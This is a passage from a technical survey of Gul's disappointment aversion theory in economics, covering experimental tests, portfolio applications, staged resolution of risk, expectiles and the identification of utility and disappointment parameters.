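Gul's theory has the second-best log-likelihood, clearly ahead of expected utility, and the estimated disappointment parameter was positive, at 0.51. But when Harrison and Swarthout assigned each student to a single best theory, they assigned hardly anyone to Gul's. Just over a quarter of the students were assigned to expected utility and most of the rest to rank-dependent utility. Harrison and Swarthout conclude that there is "virtually no support" for disappointment aversion. That seems too strong, since a theory can improve on expected utility for many people and still do worse than a more flexible theory for nearly all of them. The version of rank-dependent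 utility that did best has two parameters for probability weighting where Gul's theory has only β.

In 2013, Levon Barseghyan and co-authors studied real households' choices of insurance deductibles. They concluded that Gul's theory could not by itself explain the weights that households put on the chance of a claim. In Gul's formula, a loss with a small probability q has the weight (1 + β)q/(1 + βq), or roughly (1 + β)q. Giving rare claims much more weight than their probability therefore requires a large β, which also makes the weight rise steeply as claims become more likely. The households' estimated weights started high but did not rise this steeply.

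Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, reanalysed certainty equivalents that 179 people in Zurich stated in 2003 for 25 lotteries over gains and 25 over losses. The measure of fit, completeness, is 0 for always predicting the midpoint between the two prizes and 1 for the best possible prediction of the average answer to each lottery.

| Theory, fitted to the data | Gains | Losses |
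|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.616 | 0.590 |
| Gul's theory | 0.626 | 0.872 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.972 | 0.980 |

For gains, adding β improves very little on expected utility, apparently because a β that suits likely prizes gives far too low a value for unlikely ones. In one lottery, people valued a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs at 15.16 francs on average. With linear u, this requires a β of about 5, but the same β makes a 5% chance of 20 francs worth only 0.17 francs, against an average payoff of 1 franc.

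Earlier estimates of β did little to improve prediction either. When Einsiedler drew parameters from ranges based on previous studies instead of fitting them, the scores on gains were 0.02 for Gul's theory, 0.52 for expected utility and 0.64 for prospect theory. Prospect theory owes some of its success to flexibility. On a scale of how much conceivable behaviour a formula rules out, Gul's theory scores 0.28 on gains and prospect theory scores 0.14, but the extra restrictions in Gul's theory seem to be the wrong ones, at least for gains.

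### Replacing $0 by $90

Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, gave a counterexample in which the probabilities stay fixed. Each of two lotteries pays nothing with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the "split" lottery pays $100 or $200 with equal probability, and the "single" lottery pays $150. Someone might prefer the split lottery because the chance of winning is small and they might as well try for $200. If $90 replaces the $0 in both lotteries, the same person might prefer the single lottery because a decent amount is almost guaranteed.

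Gul's formula forbids this reversal as long as $100 remains elating. Write w for the common worst prize. Both lotteries then have a 0.1 probability of elation, and their values are

split: γ(0.1) × [u(100) + u(200)]/2 + [1 − γ(0.1)]u(w)
single: γ(0.1) × u(150) + [1 − γ(0.1)]u(w).

The terms in w are identical, so they cancel when we subtract. The preference therefore depends only on whether the average of u(100) and u(200) exceeds u(150), and raising w from $0 to $90 does not change it.

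Even when the worst prize reaches $90, $100 is still elating for a risk-averse person, who values the split lottery at no more than its average payoff of $96. For anyone else, $100 can be disappointing only if u rises more than 18(1 + β) times as much between $100 and $200 as between $90 and $100. With linear u, it rises ten times as much. Honda and Sun prove that even where the set of disappointing prizes changes, the preference can reverse at most once as w increases.

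In their experiment, 217 people saw ten rows of such pairs. The two lotteries in each pair had the same average payoff, and the worst prize rose from nothing to about $4 across the rows. Participants could switch between the two types at most once. Gul's theory, with risk aversion, predicts no switching, but 120 people switched, 63 in one direction and 57 in the other.

The nearly even split weakens this result, because people who were almost indifferent might have switched at random. Honda and Sun also find that 84% of the 120 who switched did so again in a second set of questions that varied the probability of the worst prize, compared with 41% of the others. This consistency could reflect stable preferences or a habit of putting the switching point somewhere in the middle of a list. The experiment shows that many people do not behave exactly as the formula requires, but it gives less reason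 to think that they share the particular preference in the example.

### Small and large stakes

*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) criticizes Gul's theory for treating stakes too rigidly. In a fair coin flip, the worse outcome always has the weight (1 + β)/(2 + β), whether the stake is $10 or $10,000. The paper proposes a model in which the extra weight on losses fades as the range of outcomes grows. In Gul's theory, attitudes can still depend on the stake, but only through u, since β is fixed. It is also unclear whether caution should fade, because people in the Zurich data were more cautious about the largest losses than a standard power utility function allows.

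First-order risk aversion has had little direct support in the laboratory. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt report that in 1994 Graham Loomes and Uzi Segal tested for the pattern that Gul's theory predicts and did not find it.

Zvi Safra and Segal extended Rabin's criticism of expected utility to betweenness theories in 2009. For Gul's theory, the difficulty is again the person who already faces a larger risk, such as a fair flip for $1,000. If someone with wealth W also accepts a separate bet x, an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, the value of their position is

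{E[u(W + 1,000 + x)] + (1 + β)E[u(W − 1,000 + x)]} / (2 + β).

Here β only determines how much each result of the big flip counts. Within each result, the person evaluates the small bet by expected utility. They would accept it if u were linear, so a refusal must be due to the curvature of u. If u curves enough over $100 to explain such refusals at many levels of wealth, it also implies the extreme caution about large bets that Rabin objected to. The theory therefore solves Rabin's problem only for people who ignore their other risks when they consider a small bet.

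### Stocks and a lower threshold for disappointment

Economists have used the theory to explain why many people own few stocks or none. Under expected utility with a smooth u, anyone with safe wealth should put at least a little money into an asset that beats the safe return on average, because the risk of a tiny investment is negligible. Disappointment aversion removes this conclusion. Suppose a stock beats the safe return by 25% or falls short of it by 15%, with equal probability. The first dollar is worth investing only if

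0.5 × 25 > (1 + β) × 0.5 × 15,

that is, if β is below 2/3. Take an investor with logarithmic u and a safe return of zero. With β = 0, the best investment is 133% of their wealth, which means borrowing to buy stocks. With β = 0.5 it is 27%, and with β = 1 it is nothing.

Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Jun Liu studied the choice of how much to invest in stocks in 2005, using realistic patterns of stock returns. They found that disappointment aversion could explain moderate stock holdings without a sharply curved utility function u, and that for some parameter values the best choice was to own no stocks.

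Existing risks are also a problem here. If the investor's income already depends on a large coin flip unrelated to the stock market, the first dollar is worth investing whenever the stock beats the safe return on average, even if β = 1. Routledge and Zin wanted a theory that still produced strong risk aversion in such cases.

Their solution, generalized disappointment aversion, moves the point at which disappointment begins. In the version that Honda and Sun use, an outcome disappoints only if it is no better than a fraction δ of the certainty equivalent c, which solves

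u(c) = Σ p(x)u(x) − θ Σ p(x)[u(δc) − u(x)],

where the second sum covers only outcomes x ≤ δc. The number θ plays the part of β, and δ = 1 gives Gul's theory. The table shows certainty equivalents for two even-chance lotteries with linear u and β = θ = 1.

| Lottery | Gul's theory | Generalized theory, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $90 or $110 | $96.67 | $100.00 |
| $50 or $150 | $83.33 | $86.21 |

With the lower threshold, investors are disappointed only by bad results, not by ordinary fluctuations. In a model economy, they can then become much more risk averse when a serious fall in consumption becomes more likely. Routledge and Zin showed that their theory could therefore account for the large average gap between the returns on stocks and safe assets, and for risk aversion that rises in bad times.

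However, if δ is below 1 and u is smooth, a person with safe wealth is almost neutral towards small bets, so the theory no longer explains why such a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. The change also leaves the conflict with the mixture experiments unresolved, because for any fixed c the equation is still linear in the probabilities, so the indifference curves are still straight lines and betweenness still holds.

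## Choice over time, new axioms and explicit formulas, 2010 to 2026

The lotteries considered so far pay out in a single step. Many real risks resolve gradually, and to cover them Gul's theory needs a further assumption about how people value a partly resolved risk.

### Risks that resolve in stages

Suppose someone wins a prize only if two fair coins both land heads. The prize has utility 1, nothing has utility 0, and β = 1. If they learn only the final result, they have a 1/4 chance of winning, worth

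0.25 / (1 + 0.75) = 1/7.

If they watch the coins, they may value each toss in turn. After a first head, the second toss is worth 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3. Before the first toss, an even chance of something worth 1/3 is therefore worth only 1/9. With β = 0, both answers would be 1/4.

Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, worked out when people prefer to learn everything at once. He took over two assumptions from Uzi Segal. People don't care when a risk resolves, provided it does so in one step, and they value a lottery over lotteries by replacing each later lottery with its certainty equivalent. Such a person always prefers a single step exactly when they obey negative certainty independence:

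if p is at least as good as a sure x, then λp + (1 − λ)q is at least as good as λx + (1 − λ)q,

for every lottery q and every λ between 0 and 1.

In the coin example, the second toss is exactly as good as a sure outcome with utility 1/3. When each is mixed with an even chance of nothing, the toss is worth 1/7 and the sure outcome only 1/9, because the sure outcome loses the advantage of certainty. Valuing a risk in stages replaces the later lotteries with sure outcomes like this one, so it can only lower the total value.

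Negative certainty independence permits the common Allais choices and forbids the opposite pair. Dillenberger cites a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk in which 119 of 236 people violated expected utility, but only 16 of them did so in the forbidden direction. He acknowledges that choices between losses often go the other way.

Shiri Artstein-Avidan and Dillenberger showed that, in Gul's theory, people with positive β prefer to learn the outcome in a single step and people with negative β prefer to learn it gradually. With β = −0.5, the two-coin game is worth 0.40 when resolved at once and 0.44 when resolved in stages. The theory therefore cannot describe someone who enjoys suspense about some prizes and dreads it about others.

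Gradual resolution can greatly reduce a lottery's value. Suppose a counter starts halfway up a ladder of ten steps, and a fair coin moves it one step up or down at each toss. The person wins at the top and gets nothing at the bottom, so the chance of winning is 1/2. With β = 1, the lottery is worth 1/3 if the person learns the outcome all at once, but only 1/33 if they watch each toss, because at every toss the better position gets a weight of 1/3, as if the coin were biased two to one against them. On a ladder of twenty steps, the toss-by-toss value falls to 1/1,025. Dillenberger proves that, for a broad class of preferences, enough stages can make any lottery almost as bad as getting the worst prize for sure. It is hard to believe that people dislike slow games this much, so they probably revalue their position at a few salient moments rather than at every step.

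Some evidence points in the predicted direction. Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters found in 1997 that students invested less in risky assets when they evaluated the results more often, and Michael Haigh and John List later found a stronger effect among professional traders. In both experiments, people who saw results more often could also adjust their investments more often. Charles Bellemare and co-authors removed this difference in 2005 by making everyone commit to a fixed amount for three periods, and those who expected to see every result still invested less. Loss aversion, applied to each result separately, also predicts this. Yoram Halevy's 2007 experiment provides more direct evidence. He asked people to price four two-stage lotteries, and about 40% fitted the pattern Dillenberger assumes. This group put a lower price on the lottery that resolved gradually than on those that resolved in one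 step.

### Is it irrational?

Take the Allais tickets again, with β = 1 and u($1 million) = 0.87, but let them resolve in stages. There is an 89% chance of nothing at the start. If the person escapes it, they choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. In advance they plan to gamble, since they prefer the 10% ticket, worth 0.0526. When the moment comes, however, the sure million is worth 0.87 and the gamble only

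(10/11) / (1 + 1/11) = 0.833,

so they change their minds. Someone who obeys independence never has this problem. The case for independence is that people who violate it make plans they will not carry out, and may even pay to tie their own hands.

Loomes and Sugden had defended such choices in 1986, arguing that if disappointment is a real experience, it is no mistake to take it into account. Winning nothing after an almost certain million is then a worse outcome than winning nothing on a long shot, and the two Allais choices no longer share the 89% part that the independence axiom requires people to ignore. But if any feeling can count as part of the outcome, the axiom rules out almost no choices. The defence also covers only choices that match what people will actually feel, whereas β in Gul's theory comes from choices alone.

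Gul and Outi Lantto showed in 1990 that betweenness preserves part of step-by-step planning. If the best plan has value V, it is also the best plan for an expected utility maximizer with the utility function k(x, V) from Dekel's formula. An expected utility maximizer can work backwards from the last choice to the first. At V = 0.0526, Gul's version of k gives $1 million a utility of 0.461 and $5 million a utility of 0.526. At the later choice, the gamble is worth 10/11 × 0.526 = 0.478, more than the sure million's 0.461, so the person gambles as planned.

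But they must keep using the value of the original lottery after most of its possible outcomes have been ruled out. Under independence k is the same at every value, so people don't need to remember the dangers they have escaped. A person with positive β can therefore be consistent, but only by letting those dangers influence the choice, which they should not do according to the coin argument for independence.

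Free information can also make a person worse off if they forget the past and value each stage afresh. Suppose that in the two-coin game they can swap the second toss for a sure outcome with utility 0.36, which they receive only if the first coin lands heads.

| What they see before deciding | Best choice | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep the second toss | 0.143 |
| The first toss | Swap after heads | 0.120 |
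| Both tosses at once | Swap after heads, then tails | 0.227 |

They would rather see nothing than see the first toss. However, Dillenberger proves that, under his assumptions, people who obey negative certainty independence never prefer partial information to complete information. Avoiding the first toss is not obviously unreasonable if partial news hurts, but here it also keeps them from making a better decision.

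### The lowest of many certainty equivalents

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues found a formula for the certainty equivalent that does not require guessing which outcomes disappoint. For each number z in the range of u, they define a utility function with a kink at z:

k_z(x) = u(x) if u(x) ≤ z,
k_z(x) = (u(x) + βz) / (1 + β) if u(x) > z.

They calculate the lottery's certainty equivalent under each of these functions. The certainty equivalent in Gul's theory is the lowest of these if β is positive and the highest if β is negative. The following results are for a fair coin flip between utilities 1 and 0 with β = 1, which has a value of 1/3 under Gul's formula.

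| Kink z | Utility of the certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.500 |

The minimum is at the kink that equals the lottery's own value. The formula can be read as describing a cautious person who is unsure which utility function to use and relies on the most pessimistic answer. The same construction works for a betweenness preference, with its own functions k, exactly when the preference satisfies negative certainty independence, which is also the rule that makes people prefer one-shot resolution.

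The formula helps analyze optimal choices. If a set of lotteries contains all mixtures of its members, the best one for a person with positive β is also the best one for some expected utility maximizer whose utility function is more concave than u. Known results about risk aversion then carry over. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use a version of this argument to prove that a disappointment-averse investor with concave u never puts more into a risky asset than an expected utility maximizer with the same u. An expected utility maximizer could make the same choice, so no single choice from such a set can reveal disappointment aversion, and experimenters need to compare several.

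### The theory's place among its rivals

Gul and Pesendorfer (2023), in *Lorenz Expected Utility Theory*, study all preferences for which adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Rank-dependent utility and Gul's theory belong to this class. Weighted utility generally does not, because its weights depend on the prizes.

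With the worst possible prize at utility 0, every preference in the class values a lottery at its expected utility times a discount for inequality among its possible utilities. In Gul's theory with positive β the discount is

the minimum over ω of [1 + βL(ω)] / [1 + βω],

where L(ω) is the share of total utility that comes from the worst fraction ω of outcomes. In the coin flip, the worst half contributes nothing. With β = 1 the discount is 1/1.5 = 2/3, and multiplying the expected utility of 1/2 by this gives 1/3.

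Gul's theory is the only one in the class that satisfies two axioms, betweenness and hedging. Hedging concerns a blend of two lotteries, formed by ranking each lottery's outcomes from worst to best and averaging them, in utility terms, position by position. The axiom requires the blend to be at least as good as the worse of the two lotteries. The table compares the main theories.

| Theory | Weight of the better of two prizes, at probability p | Betweenness | Hedging |
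|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p | Yes | Yes |
| Gul's theory | p / [p + (1 + β)(1 − p)] | Yes | If β ≥ 0 |
| Nehring's theory | p^σ / [p^σ + (1 + β)(1 − p)^σ] | Yes | Only if σ = 1 and β ≥ 0 |
| Rank-dependent utility | Any continuous increasing function from 0 to 1 | Only if expected utility | Yes |

For lotteries with two prizes, rank-dependent utility can reproduce Gul's weights exactly, so distinguishing the theories requires lotteries with three or more prizes. Gul and Pesendorfer show that for positive β, Gul's value is the lowest of a family of rank-dependent values. Each member of the family has a cut-off and weights the outcomes below it 1 + β times as heavily as the rest. Rank-dependent utility uses one weighting function for all lotteries, but in Gul's theory the relevant cut-off varies with the lottery because it is the point where disappointment begins.

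The two theories also differ about risks that resolve in stages. Dillenberger proves that rank-dependent utility satisfies negative certainty independence only if it reduces to expected utility. In one of his examples, a person with linear u gives a chance p of the better prize a weight of p², and so values a 71% chance of $2 at $1. A coin flip between this lottery and a sure $1 is then worth $1 to them if it resolves in stages but only $0.85 if it resolves all at once, so they prefer to find out gradually.

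Nehring's theory, which Gul and Pesendorfer credit to class notes by Klaus Nehring, addresses the strongest evidence against a constant β. No value of β alone can give a 5% chance a weight of 10% and a 90% chance a weight of 75%, but Nehring's formula gives both weights with σ = 0.64 and β = 0.36. A second parameter can account for the appeal of long shots while keeping betweenness, but the theory must drop hedging and does not explain the experimental violations of betweenness.

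Pesendorfer lists a January 2026 version of his work with Gul under the title *Lorenz Expected Utility and First Order Risk Aversion*. According to Bellini and colleagues, this version derives Gul's theory from betweenness and first-order risk aversion. In *Rank Dependent Disappointment Aversion*, Pesendorfer also describes a family of models that combines β with a probability weighting function and includes both Gul's theory and rank-dependent utility. Its members show Allais-type behaviour in general only if the weighting function is a convex power of the probability. Such a function never overweights a small chance of the best prize, so the combination does not account for both the Allais choices and a taste for long shots.

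### Expectiles and the worst case

Bellini and colleagues connected the theory to statistics. The equation that sets expected elation equal to 1 + β times expected disappointment is one that Whitney Newey and James Powell had studied in 1987, and its solution is now called an expectile. The ordinary average of a set of numbers minimizes the average squared error. An expectile does so too, except that errors on one side count more. For the coin flip with β = 1, one minimizes

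0.5(1 − v)² + 2 × 0.5v²,

and the answer is v = 1/3. Expected elation is then 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3, twice the expected disappointment of 1/6.

For positive β, the value is also the lowest expected utility that an opponent could produce by picking one event and multiplying its odds by 1 + β. The opponent would pick the event that the outcome is disappointing. In the coin flip, this raises the odds of losing from 1:1 to 2:1, so the chance of winning and the value both fall to 1/3.

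This version of the theory uses acts, which specify an outcome, not necessarily money, for each state of the world. With acts, two risks can be said to disappoint in the same states, which allows an axiom about disappointment itself. Gul's original axioms did not include one. Bellini and colleagues call this axiom disappointment hedging. If X and Y are equally good and W disappoints in the same states as X, then an equal blend of W and Y, in utility terms, is at least as good as an equal blend of W and X. For example, if X and W both pay 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and Y pays the reverse, then blending W with X leaves the coin flip unchanged, with a value of 1/3, while blending W with Y gives 1/2 for certain.

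The same idea clarifies the objection about people who already face a large risk. With linear u and β = 1, adding an independent flip for $10 does not lower the value of a fair flip for $1,000. If both bets instead win on the same side of the same coin, the person wins or loses $1,010 and the value falls by $3.33, as much as it would if the person took the small bet alone. If the small bet wins when the large one loses, the value rises by $3.33. First-order risk aversion therefore remains for risks whose losses tend to occur together, such as a job and shares in the employer, but not for unrelated risks.

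Bellini and colleagues also show how a simple learner could arrive at the same value. The learner keeps an estimate V and, after each reward U, changes it to

V + α(U − V) if U ≥ V,
V + α(1 + β)(U − V) if U < V.

The step size α shrinks over time, but slowly enough for V to reach its target from any starting point. If the rewards are bounded and drawn independently from the same lottery, V converges to the expectile. For the coin flip with β = 1, the expectile is 1/3, where the average change in V is proportional to 0.5 × 2/3 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.

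The rule resembles accounts of learning in the brain, in which dopamine neurons signal how far a reward exceeds or falls short of what the animal expected. Bellini and colleagues cite a 2004 study of Parkinson's patients, who learned more from bad outcomes when off their medication and more from good ones when on it. This finding makes unequal weights biologically plausible, but it does not show that the same weights apply to a single choice between described lotteries, such as the Allais choices, which involves no learning from repetition.

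### Recovering u and β from choices

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues first recover u from only the preferences that hold when both options are mixed with any third lottery, and then recover β. They set the utilities of the worst and best prizes at 0 and 1. If β is positive, u(x) is the highest chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, for which the person prefers a sure x both before and after any such mixing. If the certainty equivalent of an even chance of the best or worst prize has utility m, then β = 1/m − 2. For the coin flip, m = 1/3 and β = 1. This proves that choices determine both parameters, but no experimenter can check every mixture.

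Bellini and colleagues need only one question to find β once they have a sure outcome whose utility lies halfway between those of two prizes. They ask what chance P of the better prize makes a gamble between the two as good as that outcome. Then

β = (2P − 1) / (1 − P).

An experimenter can find the halfway outcome with three coin flips, without knowing u. The experimenter first asks for the certainty equivalent z of a fair flip between two prizes, then for the certainty equivalents of a fair flip between the better prize and z and a fair flip between z and the worse prize. In Gul's theory, the utility of z is exactly halfway between those of the last two answers. If the original prizes have utilities 1 and 0 and β = 1, the three answers have utilities 1/3, 5/9 and 1/9, and P is 2/3. The theory also requires P to be the same for any other pair of prizes, so the procedure can test the theory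 as well as measure β. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt found that β changes with the chance of success, but this procedure would not reveal such a change because it measures β at only one probability.

Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, considers an observer who knows how often people choose each option from each set of lotteries, but not which choices come from the same person. If everyone obeys Gul's theory, only one joint distribution of u and β can produce those frequencies. The proof uses lotteries that are exactly as good as some mixture of the two best prizes. In these lotteries, only the best prize elates, so trade-offs among the other prizes depend only on u, while trade-offs involving the best prize also depend on β. The observer can separate u from β by varying the mixture.

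The distribution is not unique for betweenness preferences in general. With three prizes, two people who share the same indifference line through the sure middle prize could swap all their lines below it without changing the choice frequencies. For weighted utility, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. Lin's theorem assumes that each preference has a single β. If β varies with the chance of success, variation within each person could appear in the recovered distribution as differences between people.
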